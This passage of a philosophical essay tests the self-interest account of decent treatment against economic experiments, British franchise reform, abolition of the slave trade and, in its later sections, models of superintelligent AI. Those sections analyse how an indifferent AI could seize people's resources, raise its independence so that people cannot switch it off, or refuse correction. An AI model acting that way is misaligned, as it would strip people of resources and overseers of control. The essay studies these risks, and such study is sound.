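In the ordinary game, a dictator can only withhold money, whereas Big wants to burn Little. Some experimenters have also let dictators take money from the recipient. Engel reported that this option made no significant difference, but FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked his analysis and found that the option clearly reduced giving, though most of his results held up. Some people who give in the ordinary game may only be avoiding the meanest choice available,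 and giving nothing looks less mean when they could have taken the recipient's money.

Dictators might also give because the experimenter is watching. The encyclopedia article *Ultimatum game* describes an experiment in which Bolton and Zwick (1995) compared the effects of anonymity and punishment. In the ordinary ultimatum game, 30 per cent of outcomes matched what theory predicts for purely self-interested players. Greater anonymity raised this to 46 per cent, and removing the recipient's power to punish raised it to nearly 100 per cent. This result is much bleaker than Engel's, perhaps partly because the proposers had to choose between an even split and one that favoured themselves, so they could not make the small gifts that many dictators make.

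People also adjust to power unevenly. *Power gained, power lost* (2008) reports four experiments, some of which moved players from one game to the other. The researchers expected people to demand much more after gaining power but only slightly less after losing it. If people generally behave this way, the weak are treated worse as soon as they lose power, and their treatment improves only slowly when they regain it.

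According to *Social preferences across different populations*, Ensminger (2004) found that people more involved in market trade made higher offers in both games. Traders need to treat customers well, and perhaps the habit extends to strangers who will never be customers. But the finding is only a correlation, and people who are already generous to strangers may find it easier to trade with them.

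### A little power and none

Handgraaf, Van Dijk and colleagues (2008), in *Less power or powerless*, studied what happens between these two extremes, using a modified ultimatum game in which a refusal may shrink both shares instead of destroying all the money. Suppose the proposer keeps 7 coins and offers 3. In the ordinary game, a refusal costs her all 7. If a refusal shrinks both shares by a tenth, it costs her 0.7 and the recipient 0.3. If it shrinks nothing, the recipient is powerless, and they are playing a dictator game. In the restraint condition, the harm H falls from 7 to 0.7 and then to 0, so offers should fall at each step.

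Offers fell as the balance of power shifted towards the proposer, but rose again when the recipient had no power at all. The experimenters' explanation is that proposers felt socially responsible for a completely powerless recipient, but saw one who could still do a little damage as an opponent. Many people probably know the feeling. A man may haggle fiercely with a poor stallholder and then give the coins he saved to a beggar.

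The recipients did not anticipate this. They preferred more power to less and expected to do better with it, especially when the alternative was to have none.

The self-interest account predicts most of the pattern but gets the last step wrong. A weak threat can apparently remove concern for someone without giving them much protection. Still, the recipients' caution was reasonable. The proposers were dividing money that an experimenter had just handed them, and they had no use for the recipient's land or labour. An enslaved field hand in Jamaica was about as powerless as a person can be, yet few planters felt responsible for him as a result.

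### The threat of revolution

People who cannot retaliate alone can sometimes do so together. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) use this to explain why the rich men who governed nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer men the vote. In their theory, the poor can threaten revolution only at certain times, such as during a slump. The rich can calm them then with money, but the poor know that the rich have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. The vote solves this because it gives the poor some control over taxes and spending even when they cannot threaten revolution.

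Suppose a revolution would be worth 30 coins to each worker over the next twenty years, after allowing for the bloodshed. The rich can pay each worker at most 5 coins in any one year, and they will pay only when a revolt is possible, which happens one year in ten. A worker can then expect only about 10 coins over the twenty years, so he does better by revolting. If having the vote brings him 2 coins every year, it is worth 40 coins over the same period, and he does not revolt. The rich would rather pay him 10, but he has no reason to accept their promises.

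Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits this theory fairly well. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, describe a depression, two poor harvests and riots across the southern countryside in the years before it. More riots followed when the House of Lords blocked a reform bill in October 1831. By the next spring, popular societies had organised on such a scale that many people feared a revolution, and the Act became law in June.

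But even after the Act, only one man in seven could vote, and most of the farm labourers who had rioted still could not. The Whigs, who passed it, generally tried to satisfy the middle class in order to isolate the radicals. A government can evidently meet a threat from many people by making concessions to only some of them.

Lizzeri and Persico (2004) propose a rival explanation in which fear matters much less. When few people can vote, politicians win elections by handing out jobs and favours. As the electorate grows, favours become too expensive, and politicians compete by providing things everyone uses, such as sewers. Britain's growing cities badly needed sewers, so many existing voters stood to gain from a larger electorate. Kaufmann and Pape also mention businessmen who wanted more seats for the towns and farming interests that hoped for more for the larger counties.

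Each explanation may be true of different reforms. Neither requires that the people in power believed workers were entitled to vote. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing social values mattered more when women got the vote.

### When interests converge

The American legal scholar Derrick Bell made a related argument in 1980 about *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation in state schools was unconstitutional. Black Americans had been attacking segregated schools for about a century, so Bell asked what had changed. His *interest-convergence thesis* is that white Americans accommodate black people's interest in racial equality only when it coincides with interests of their own. Mills uses a contract among whites to explain how a racial order lasts, and Bell adds an account of when whites will relax it.

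Bell thought that several interests had come together by 1954. Segregation embarrassed the United States as it competed with the Soviet Union for the friendship of African and Asian countries. Black soldiers had returned from the Second World War still lacking the freedom they had fought for, and their anger worried the government. Some white people had also concluded that the South would not industrialise properly while it remained segregated. There is good evidence for the first of these interests, since the federal government complained in its brief in the case that discrimination was damaging foreign relations.

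Justin Driver (2011) objects that neither black nor white Americans share a single set of interests. A great many white southerners thought the decision ruinous and fought it for years, so it is odd to say that it served white interests. The thesis is also hard to refute, because nearly every reform benefits somebody powerful and a historian can usually find that benefit afterwards. Even if Bell is right about the timing, the judges could rule only because black families and their lawyers kept bringing cases, often at considerable risk.

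A better test of the self-interest account would be a reform in which powerful people knowingly lost a great deal and got little in return.

### Britain and the slave trade

Kaufmann and Pape think Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade was such a case, and the most expensive in modern history. British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. For the next sixty years, Britain bribed, threatened and occasionally attacked other countries to make them stop too. About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mainly of disease. Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15 per cent by 1850.

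Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost 1.78 per cent of Britain's national income a year. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of theirs in development aid between 1975 and 1996, excluding aid with commercial conditions.

| Cost to Britain, 1808–67 | Yearly average, per cent of national income |
|---|---|
| Navy, courts and diplomacy | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave-owners | 0.09 |
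| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies for slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24 |
| Total, as Kaufmann and Pape give it | 1.78 |

The entries actually add up to 1.95, and the difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the supplies for slave traders. More importantly, the campaign itself and the compensation came to only 0.14 per cent. Most of the rest is business that Britain might have done if it had gone on buying and selling people, so the total depends on estimates of what would have happened. But these lost profits belong in a test of the self-interest account, because they are the g in the restraint condition, the amount that an agent gains by mistreating someone.

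The estimate does not show that Britain lost more by ending the slave trade than it had made from it. Lester recounts that Jeremy Clarkson claimed in the *Sunday Times* that the navy's operations had cost more than Britain had earlier earned from slavery. Alex Renton complained that this was untrue, and the newspaper dismissed his complaint until he went to the press regulator.

Kaufmann and Pape consider several selfish motives Britain might have had for the campaign. French and American observers suspected that Britain wanted control of the seas, but its new West African bases were thousands of miles from the valuable sea routes and had almost no use except against slavers. Some abolitionists promised that trade with Africa in other goods would grow, but it did not. Britain might also have wanted to deprive its competitors of slaves once it had given up its own. But by the late 1830s, doing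 so mainly raised the price of sugar, which hurt British consumers and helped hardly anyone except the West Indian planters, who had lost their political influence.

An older theory is that slavery in the sugar islands was already in decline and that British capitalism no longer needed it. Kaufmann and Pape regard it as discredited, and sugar production had reached a record high in 1805. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, also denies that the slave trade ended on its own with the rise of industrial capitalism.

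The British knew what they were paying for abolition, because its opponents publicised the costs energetically. Between 1835 and 1846, duties that protected sugar from the British colonies against cheaper slave-grown sugar cost consumers at least £5 million a year, and Parliament debated them at length.

Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes newer archival research by the economic historians Gwee and Tan that supports the same conclusion. At the peak of the campaign, around 1850, more than 14 per cent of the navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol. Opponents tried to end the patrols, and Gwee and Tan find that ideology was the main factor in how members of Parliament voted on whether to do so. The patrols freed about 150,000 people but reduced the slave trade only modestly, which makes it more surprising that Parliament kept paying for them.

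### Fear of God and fear of voters

Self-interest also played a part in the campaign, however. Most of its supporters were Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England, and many of them feared God's punishment. They believed that God punished whole nations for their sins, and many people took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as evidence of his anger. A defender of the self-interest account can argue that these people fit it, because the restraint condition counts harm by anyone who acts for the victim. That would include God, whose punishment they would have feared much more than retaliation by a victim's relatives.

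Fear of God's punishment may explain why the Dissenters were willing to give up so much to end slavery, but they expected God to punish slavery because they already thought it was a terrible wrong. They believed Africans were God's children and had the same power of reason as anyone else.

The Dissenters who opposed slavery also had worldly motives. They had to pay tithes to the Church of England and could not attend the universities. They saw the Church, the aristocracy and the planters as a single corrupt establishment, so attacking slavery was also a way to attack their own oppressors. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the abolitionists cared more about reforming England than about any duty to humanity. Many had little respect for African cultures and hoped to turn freed slaves into pious and docile workers.

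Politicians who cared little about slavery could still support the campaign to win Dissenters' votes. After 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate, and the gap between the two main parties in the elections from 1835 to 1857 was never more than 16 per cent. A government that proposed to admit slave-grown sugar on equal terms fell in 1841. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll", in which a party accepts the costs of a moral cause to stay in power. The slaves had little power over Parliament themselves, but they had the support of people with some influence over it.

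Slaves in Jamaica revolted in 1831, and militias led by planters killed hundreds of them and burned Methodist and Baptist churches. The revolt seems to have helped their cause in Britain mainly because the reprisals disgusted the public.

Power also affected how Britain treated other countries. It began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845, and in 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours to burn slave ships. But when it claimed in 1841 the right to check ships flying the American flag, the United States objected fiercely and Britain backed down. The restraint condition explains this difference well. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against making a myth of the campaign against the slave trade and advises liberals to use force sparingly.

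The terms of emancipation favoured the powerful as well. In 1833 Parliament granted the slave-owners £20 million in compensation, while the slaves had to go on working for them as "apprentices". Most abolitionist leaders opposed the payment because they denied that anyone could own a person. Marginal Revolution defends it as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. If that is true, it is because the owners were able to obstruct abolition. The slaves, who had a far better claim to compensation, had much less power to insist on it.

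Self-interest therefore explains a good deal about when Parliament acted, whom it paid and which countries it was willing to bully, but much less about why so many people cared about the slaves at all. Kaufmann and Pape think such expensive moral campaigns are rare because hardly any society cares enough about foreigners to pay for one solely for their sake. Yet 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned Parliament in 1789 to abolish the slave trade, although they expected to lose exports to Africa and had no need of the people on the slave ships and no reason to fear them.

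## Agents strong enough to take instead of trade

The cutlers of Sheffield did not need the people on the slave ships, but they did need their customers and one another. Even the planters needed ships, soldiers and buyers for their sugar. Premise 4, that there is no prudential reason to treat people well if you neither depend on them nor fear their retaliation, also covers an agent that needs and fears nobody. To such an agent, everyone is in the position of the powerless foreigner in the grain market, so mistreating anyone is in its interest whenever the gain, g, is above zero.

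This removes most of the protection the weak could get from other people. The landlord mended his disabled tenant's roof because the tenant's sister kept the landlord's accounts. If he had no use for an accountant and no court could punish him, her threat to resign would give him no reason to mend it.

No human has ever been in this position, but philosophers have long imagined it, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think a machine could one day reach it.

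### The strong man, the Athenians and God

Glaucon's pact in Plato's *Republic* is for people who are too weak to do wrong safely. He says that anyone who had the power to do so and was "in reality a man" would never make such an agreement, because he would be "mad" to make it. He adds that if someone could do whatever he liked and still refused to wrong anyone, people would think him a pitiable fool. They would praise him in public, but only because they were afraid of being wronged themselves.

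Glaucon's strong man would not be "mad" to join the agreement if he wanted nothing that belonged to his neighbours. Glaucon's claim also requires him to be stronger than all of them together. A wrestler who can beat any man in town still has reason to join, because he cannot beat the whole town. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles complains that the weak invented conventional justice to intimidate the strong. If they succeeded, the people they intimidated were not as strong as Glaucon's claim requires.

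Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, describes a real case that comes closer. In 416 BC, Athens sent 38 ships to the small neutral island of Melos and demanded that it submit. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss whether the demand was right. They said that right is in question only between equals in power, "while the strong do what they can and the weak suffer ...".

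The Melians therefore had to appeal to Athens's interests. They said that Athens might need fair treatment itself if its empire ever fell, that other neutral cities would become its enemies, and that Sparta would come to help its colonists on Melos. Each argument, if true, would increase the right-hand side of the restraint condition. The Athenians replied that they were willing to risk the fall of their empire, that the neutral cities on the mainland did not worry them much, and that Sparta would not cross a sea that Athens controlled. They also thought that sparing a defiant island would make them look weak to their subjects. The Melians refused to submit, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery. On the self-interest account, the Melians could complain only that the Athenians had miscalculated.

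Athens still had subjects to impress and a rival to worry about, but Hobbes describes an agent with neither. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, a later chapter of *Leviathan*, he asks what gives God the right to rule people and make them suffer. He answers that the right comes from God's "irresistible power", not from his having created them, as if they owed him obedience out of gratitude. By nature, Hobbes argues, everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. People give this right up for their own safety, because none of them can enforce it. A man with irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up, and could have ruled the others "according to his own discretion".

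Hobbes applies this to Job, the good man in the Bible who loses his children, his wealth and his health. Job's friends assume he has sinned. God answers Job by pointing to his own power, asking where Job was when he laid the foundations of the earth. Hobbes takes this answer to confirm that Job was innocent, and concludes that God may make innocent people suffer, just as he makes animals suffer even though they cannot sin.

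This is premise 4 applied very consistently. Hobbes explicitly bases God's right to rule on his omnipotence, whereas many believers would say it has something to do with his goodness. His argument would therefore work equally well for a cruel omnipotent being. He also goes further than the premise allows. If a very strong agent owes people nothing, they have a prudential reason to obey it, but it does not follow that they have a duty to, so someone who found a way to resist would do nothing wrong.

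For Hobbes, people owe one another peace partly because even the strongest of them has to sleep. A machine need not share this weakness. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI, unlike a human being, could copy itself as many times as its computing resources allowed. It adds that deals between people tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and warns that there may be no such balance between people and a sufficiently intelligent and autonomous AI.

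### Why comparative advantage is not enough

The economic theory of *comparative advantage* seems reassuring, because it shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Suppose that in an hour a strong agent can make 10 tools or grow 10 sacks of grain, while a village can make 1 tool or grow 4 sacks. If the village trades 2 sacks for 1 of the agent's tools, both are better off. The agent would have had to give up 2 tools to grow those sacks itself, and the village would have had to give up 4 sacks to make the tool.

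But the theory compares trade only with no contact. If the village sells 40 sacks a day at this price, the agent pays 20 tools for grain that would otherwise cost it 40, and so gains 20. It might do better by sending guards to seize the grain, at a cost of 15 tools, or by clearing the villagers off and farming the land with its own machines. Suppose the land would bring it 60 tools a day after all costs.

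| What the strong agent does | Its daily gain, in tools |
|---|---|
| Leaves the village alone | 0 |
| Trades | 20 |
| Seizes the grain | 25 |
| Takes the land | 60 |

Comparative advantage guarantees that trading is better for the agent than leaving the village alone. Whether trading is also better than taking depends on how much the agent would lose by using force and how much the land is worth to it without the villagers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, make the general point that intelligent, rational agents will trade and cooperate, but only as long as they gain more that way than they could by force or other means.

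Hall and Waser suggested that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because trade and cooperation are useful for almost any purpose. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, replying partly to them, accept this for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, since trade may then be the easiest way for it to get what people have. A stronger machine could have better options than trade. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that such a machine might still limit how much it took if people could flee to a rival machine, but people with nowhere to go would not have this protection.

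Losing their land is worse for the villagers than losing their grain, because an agent that takes the land has no use for them alive. They may still be good farmers, but they take up soil that the agent can use more profitably. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, gives the example of American horses and mules, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Horses could pull a plough as well as before, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

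The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that comparative advantage could keep most people in well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at every task, because the supply of AI will always be limited. But Mohseni reports that Smith allows an exception much like the village's land. If energy can be turned into computing power, it could be profitable to starve people and use the energy to make more AI.

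### An agent that does not care what happens to people

Benson-Tilsen and Soares support their claim with a deliberately simple model. The universe is divided into regions, and people live in one of them. The agent cares how the other regions end up but is indifferent to the one with people. It can use resources from any region, including the one with people, to change the others.

In their toy example, each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible outside the human region. Suppose the human row is 1010 and the only other row is 0000. If the agent leaves the human row alone, it has to burn two digits of the other row to turn the remaining two into 1s. If it burns the whole human row instead, it can turn all four digits of the other row into 1s.

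A little concern for people would not be enough to protect them. If the agent also valued an untouched human row as much as one extra 1, leaving the row alone would be worth 3, which is still less than 4. The agent would have to value the untouched row at more than 2 to leave it alone. The wrong kind of concern would not protect people either. An agent that wanted 1s everywhere would rewrite the human row too, whatever the people living there preferred.

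The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the argument obvious. They also admit that their agent is more or less omniscient and that the model treats other powerful agents only crudely. The humans in the example don't hide, bargain or fight back. The model therefore shows what an agent would do if it were powerful and indifferent, but gives no reason to think that any particular machine will be either.

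### How much leverage people would need

In Mohseni's model, people can be useful and can fight back. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its main result is easy to check. People and an AI divide one unit of resources, and three numbers determine whether people can do well.

The AI's *independence*, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without people. It is 0 if the AI can do nothing without human labour and institutions, and 1 if it doesn't need them at all. The *cost of conflict*, γ, is what the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce. The share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before the AI existed is x_h. They may not need everything they used to have, because the AI also helps them produce more with the same resources. If they can do four times as much with each field and each unit of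 energy, a quarter of what they had is enough.

Suppose the AI gives people a share x that is large enough to keep them working. It then works at full productivity with the remaining 1 − x. Without an agreement, it has all the resources but only θ of its productivity, and it also loses γ. If it does not care about people, it will agree only if

1 − x > θ − γ

or, rearranged, x < 1 − θ + γ. People come out ahead only if x is more than x_h. So there is a share that the AI would accept and that leaves people better off than before only if

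x_h < 1 − θ + γ

This inequality shows when an agent can gain from treating others decently, whereas the restraint condition shows when it gains from mistreating them. The inequality has 1 − θ in place of dependence and γ in place of retaliation. The table shows what happens when people need a quarter of the resources.

| Independence, θ | Cost of conflict, γ | Limit on what the AI will give, 1 − θ + γ | Is this more than 0.25? |
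|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |

When θ is 0.9, people are still useful, as the theory of comparative advantage implies. But they add only a tenth of the AI's output, and an AI that does not care about them will not give up a quarter of the resources for that.

If people can also destroy a fifth of the AI's output by fighting, it will give them enough. But it gets less than 0.75 by sharing with them and would get 0.9 if they did not exist, so it shares only to avoid a fight. Mohseni does not count this as a mutually beneficial relationship. The arrangement also gives the AI a good reason to look for a way to win while losing less output.

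The AI's total output does not appear in the condition, so an AI that produced a thousand times as much would offer people the same share if θ and γ stayed the same. But θ and γ would probably change as output grew. If people can destroy 20 units of output, they can destroy a fifth of what an AI producing 100 units makes, but only a fiftieth of what one producing 1,000 makes. Robots that could mine, build and repair everything a computer needs would raise θ. An AI might have a reason to raise θ deliberately, since *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that it could be rational for a self-preserving AI to end its dependence on people so that they could not switch it off. The town that disarmed the hill villagers before putting them to work in its quarry reasoned similarly.

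Mohseni assumes that θ rises and γ falls as AI becomes more capable, but says he has not shown this. If new kinds of work for people keep appearing, for example, θ might never reach 1.

### Agreements that leave people worse off

Even when the condition holds, it shows only that a good agreement is possible. Bargaining guarantees each side no more than its disagreement point, which is what it would get if the talks failed. People who hope to gain from living alongside AI usually measure that gain against the no-interaction baseline, which is what they would have if the AI did not exist. The weaker side's disagreement point can be much lower than that baseline.

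Suppose people's lives were worth 100 before the AI arrived, and they would lose half of this if bargaining failed. An offer of 51 is then worth accepting. Both sides prefer it to a fight, but it leaves people with about half of what they had.

The Athenians made the Melians an offer of this kind when they said the islanders could keep their land if they became allies and paid tribute. The envoys said this would be good for both sides, because the Melians would escape the worst and Athens would profit by not destroying them. That was true if one takes the arrival of the Athenian fleet for granted. Gauthier designed his proviso to rule out such bargains, but a party that can impose them has no prudential reason to accept the proviso.

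People can end up with a bad bargain even if the AI depends on them completely. In Mohseni's model, advantages such as greater patience, speed or ability to commit itself may give the AI more bargaining power. As that power approaches the maximum, people get either what they would have if bargaining failed or what it takes to keep them working, whichever is more. Slave-owners likewise depended heavily on the people they enslaved, and gave them little more than it took to keep them in the fields.

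People also get little if they can replace one another. Mohseni shows that when an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without a deal. Similarly, a master who needs a carter, but no particular one, can treat every carter badly if there are plenty of them and they don't act together.

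### How much the AI would have to care

When the AI needs no one (θ = 1) and would lose nothing in a fight (γ = 0), people keep their earlier standard of living only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni uses "care" to mean the weight the AI gives to people's welfare when it acts, and he makes no claim about whether it feels anything. This weight is α, and the AI gives the remaining 1 − α to its own goal. The value of α ranges from 0, for an AI that is indifferent to people, to 1, for an AI that cares only about them.

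Let κ be the AI's capability, meaning how much of its goal it can achieve with one unit of resources. Leaving people the share x_h costs the AI κx_h of its goal and gives them their earlier level of welfare, b_H. This is worth doing only if αb_H > (1 − α)κx_h, so α must be greater than

κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

In Mohseni's units b_H is about 0.63. If people need a quarter of the resources, the figures are as follows.

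| The AI's capability, κ | How much it must care, α |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 0.28 |
| 10 | more than 0.80 |
| 100 | more than 0.98 |
| 1,000 | more than 0.997 |

These figures are minimums however the two sides bargain. They rise with capability because a more capable AI gives up more of its goal for every field it leaves to people. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, the required level of care is even higher, about 0.87 at a capability of 10 and 0.99 at 100.

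The value of α depends on the units used to measure the AI's goal and people's welfare. If b_H were 63 instead of 0.63, the minimum at a capability of 100 would fall from 0.98 to 0.28, although the AI would behave in exactly the same way. So 0.98 does not mean that the AI has to be 98 per cent benevolent. Whatever the units, the required care approaches 1 as capability grows.

Even this depends on what Mohseni calls the *premise of insatiable goals*. He assumes that as the AI becomes more capable, the value of another unit of resources to it grows without limit relative to the value of that unit to people. An AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible might fit this description, but one that wanted to run a single railway well would not, because it would eventually have all the track and electricity it could use.

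Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings. About 42 per cent of them required an α of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal increased with its capability, and none did when it didn't. He warns that these percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities, but they show how strongly the required α depends on whether the goal's value increases with capability.

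Supposing that the AI cares about people does little to help defend the self-interest account. Under premise 4, only interests in the narrow sense count, so the AI would still owe people nothing, and they would depend on its goodwill as Hume's weak creatures depend on human compassion.

### Rulers who no longer need workers

The strong agent can be a human ruler. Suppose a king collects 100 coins a year in taxes from his workers and spends 30 on schools and doctors for them. Without these, the workers would produce less and his taxes would fall to 50, so even a selfish king keeps paying for them. Then he buys machines that do all the work, and his income no longer depends on anyone's health or education. Stopping the payments now saves him 30 coins and costs him nothing unless people revolt. If he expects a one in ten chance of a revolt that would cost him 200 coins, he still gains 10 coins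 on average by stopping.

Mohseni reports a similar argument from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and others. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and that automation would remove this reason. Mohseni cites *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Drago and Laine, for the same mechanism, and compares it with evidence that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them.

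If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, Europe's rulers gave workers the vote because workers could threaten a revolution. A strike would not hurt a ruler with automated factories, and a ruler with automated soldiers would have less to fear from a crowd. But rulers may also keep schools open out of habit, pride or concern for the people who use them. Norway has had a lot of oil for decades and is still a democracy, so a government can keep serving people even when it no longer needs their work.

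The danger is also greater for some people than for others. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls something the AI needs, such as the supply of computer chips. This elite stays above its earlier standard of living without any care from the AI until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an α of 0.81 even when θ is 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the others have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict, which seems realistic but is not a result of the model. In such a society, most people's welfare would depend on whether the elite cared about them. The same would be true if AI remained a tool with no goals of its own, because the strong agent would then be whoever controlled it.

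### Whether a strong agent would bother to harm anyone

An agent that doesn't need people may also have little reason to harm them. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less incentive to deceive people. According to Mohseni, Barnett also argues that people who only want to consume things take few resources to satisfy, so an AI with a limited goal has little reason to harm those people.

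This is a claim about g in the restraint condition. An agent that does not need people's work has no reason to enslave them, and if it does not fear them, it has no reason to strike first. Greater capability might also make it easier to stay out of their way, for instance by collecting energy in space. Epicurus's wise person, who needs very little, would be a safe neighbour even with unlimited power.

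Mohseni agrees that if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what people have, they would be no worse off, though the relationship would no longer be mutually beneficial. He doubts this would be true of an AI with insatiable goals, which could outbid people for land, energy and materials without starting a war or bearing anyone a grudge. Orangutans have lost a great deal of forest to people who had nothing against them but wanted to produce palm oil.

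Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar argument against the physicist Frank Tipler, who thinks resources are so abundant that powerful machines will leave people alone. An agent that wants as much as possible can take the Earth's energy as well, even if there is far more elsewhere in the solar system. It would spare the Earth only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded, which they find implausible because people already profit from the Earth's resources with much cruder tools. But this argument, too, applies only to an agent that always has a use for more.

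Mohseni has a further answer to Barnett that does not depend on insatiable goals. People may want to be able to correct a powerful AI, and not merely to live comfortably beside it. This is less cheap for the AI to grant, because a correction could stop it from achieving its goal. Let c be the weight that people give to keeping control, compared with consumption, and ρ the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and would otherwise achieve its goal completely, it must care about people by at least

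ρ / (ρ + c)

or it will not leave them in control. With c at 0.3, the minimum is 0.25 if people would correct the AI one time in ten, and about 0.67 if they would do so six times in ten. The more effective people's control is, the more the AI has to care about them to accept it. Unlike the earlier bound, this one does not rise with the AI's capability. It does assume that no amount of extra consumption could make up for losing control altogether, and some people would probably accept that trade.

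Barnett's reply is therefore a good one when the agent has modest goals and people are content to be left alone. Such an agent might leave people their farms and power stations for centuries. But if it later found a use for the land and took it, premise 4 implies that it would not wrong them.

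## What could still restrain the strongest agent

Several writers think self-interest could restrain a very strong agent, even one that has a use for what people own. It might want what people will produce next year as well as what they have now, or it might rely on laws that also protect people. It might also worry that something stronger exists.

### Punishment, flight and tax

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that gives no weight to anyone's welfare and wants people's zinc to make paperclips. Thompson makes the people weaker in stages and asks each time whether the AI would still leave them anything.

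At first, people can punish the AI. If it steals the zinc instead of buying it, they can take the zinc back and impose a penalty, such as a fine or a limit on its electricity. The AI will buy if it expects a penalty, but people will impose one only if that costs them less than tolerating the theft. If enforcement costs 15 coins, they will act against a theft that costs them 20 coins but not against one that costs them 10. Thompson accepts this and compares it to societies tolerating some crime because preventing all of it would be too expensive. But an AI could take a great deal through many small thefts. People might punish even small thefts at a loss to deter later ones, but that makes sense only if they will deal with the AI again, and this first game has only one round.

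Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people will move to a rival that takes less. It may therefore do better by *skimming*, taking some of the zinc each year but leaving enough that people stay. This protects people only if they can leave and the rivals do not cooperate. The slave-owners prevented this kind of protection by agreeing to return one another's runaways.

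Then he removes the rivals. A ruler whose subjects cannot leave has what the economist Mancur Olson called an *encompassing interest* in their output: if they produce less, there is less for the ruler to take. Suppose a village grows 100 sacks of grain a year. The ruler can take 60 every year and leave the villagers enough to make planting worthwhile. Or it can take all 100 now, after which the villagers plant much less and it gets only 20 a year. Let w again be the weight it gives to the next year compared with the present one. Taxing is at least as good as taking everything if

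60/(1 − w) ≥ 100 + 20w/(1 − w)

which means that w must be at least 0.5. At 0.9, taxing is worth 600 sacks and taking everything 280. The ruler needs more patience if it can get more grain after robbing the village.

| What the ruler gets each later year if it takes everything now | How much weight it must give the next year to tax instead |
|---|---|
| 20 | at least 0.5 |
| 40 | at least 0.67 |
| 50 | at least 0.8 |
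| 60 or more | no weight below 1 is enough |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it could make backups of itself and would have no natural lifespan. He thinks it might even commit to a fixed tax so that people would produce more. He admits that it could also enslave them, but thinks it would then feed, educate and nurse them as far as this increased what it could take, and that its self-interest would protect them from "gratuitous cruelty". But self-interest would not protect them from profitable cruelty, which was common on the sugar plantations. It also gives the ruler no reason to feed a villager who is too old to work.

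Patience can also make things worse for the villagers. Suppose the ruler could spend 300 sacks on machines that would farm the land without them and, from next year, yield 80 sacks a year instead of the 60 it collects in tax. The extra 20 sacks a year are worth 20w/(1 − w). That is 180 sacks when w is 0.9, too little to justify spending 300, but 380 when w is 0.95, so the more patient ruler buys the machines. The long life that Thompson expects to make an AI gentler could therefore also give it a reason to invest in no longer needing people.

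### Paying in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it does not care about later harvests. It would seize a full crop, so the villagers grow only enough to eat, which is hardly worth stealing. If the AI wants more grain, it has to pay for it in advance. Suppose it could gain 30 now by ignoring the villagers and doing something else, or 50 later from a harvest it had paid for. The AI will pay if it values a later gain at least 0.6 times as much as a present one. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's model of bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

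Thompson calls this the bleakest of his cases, but in his ranking of outcomes the villagers do best when they trade, and much better than when a ruler taxes them. The result seems too optimistic, because the game ends when they deliver the grain, before the AI can take back its payment. It also depends on the villagers being free to refuse to work, and an AI that can seize grain at will can probably put guards over the people who grow it.

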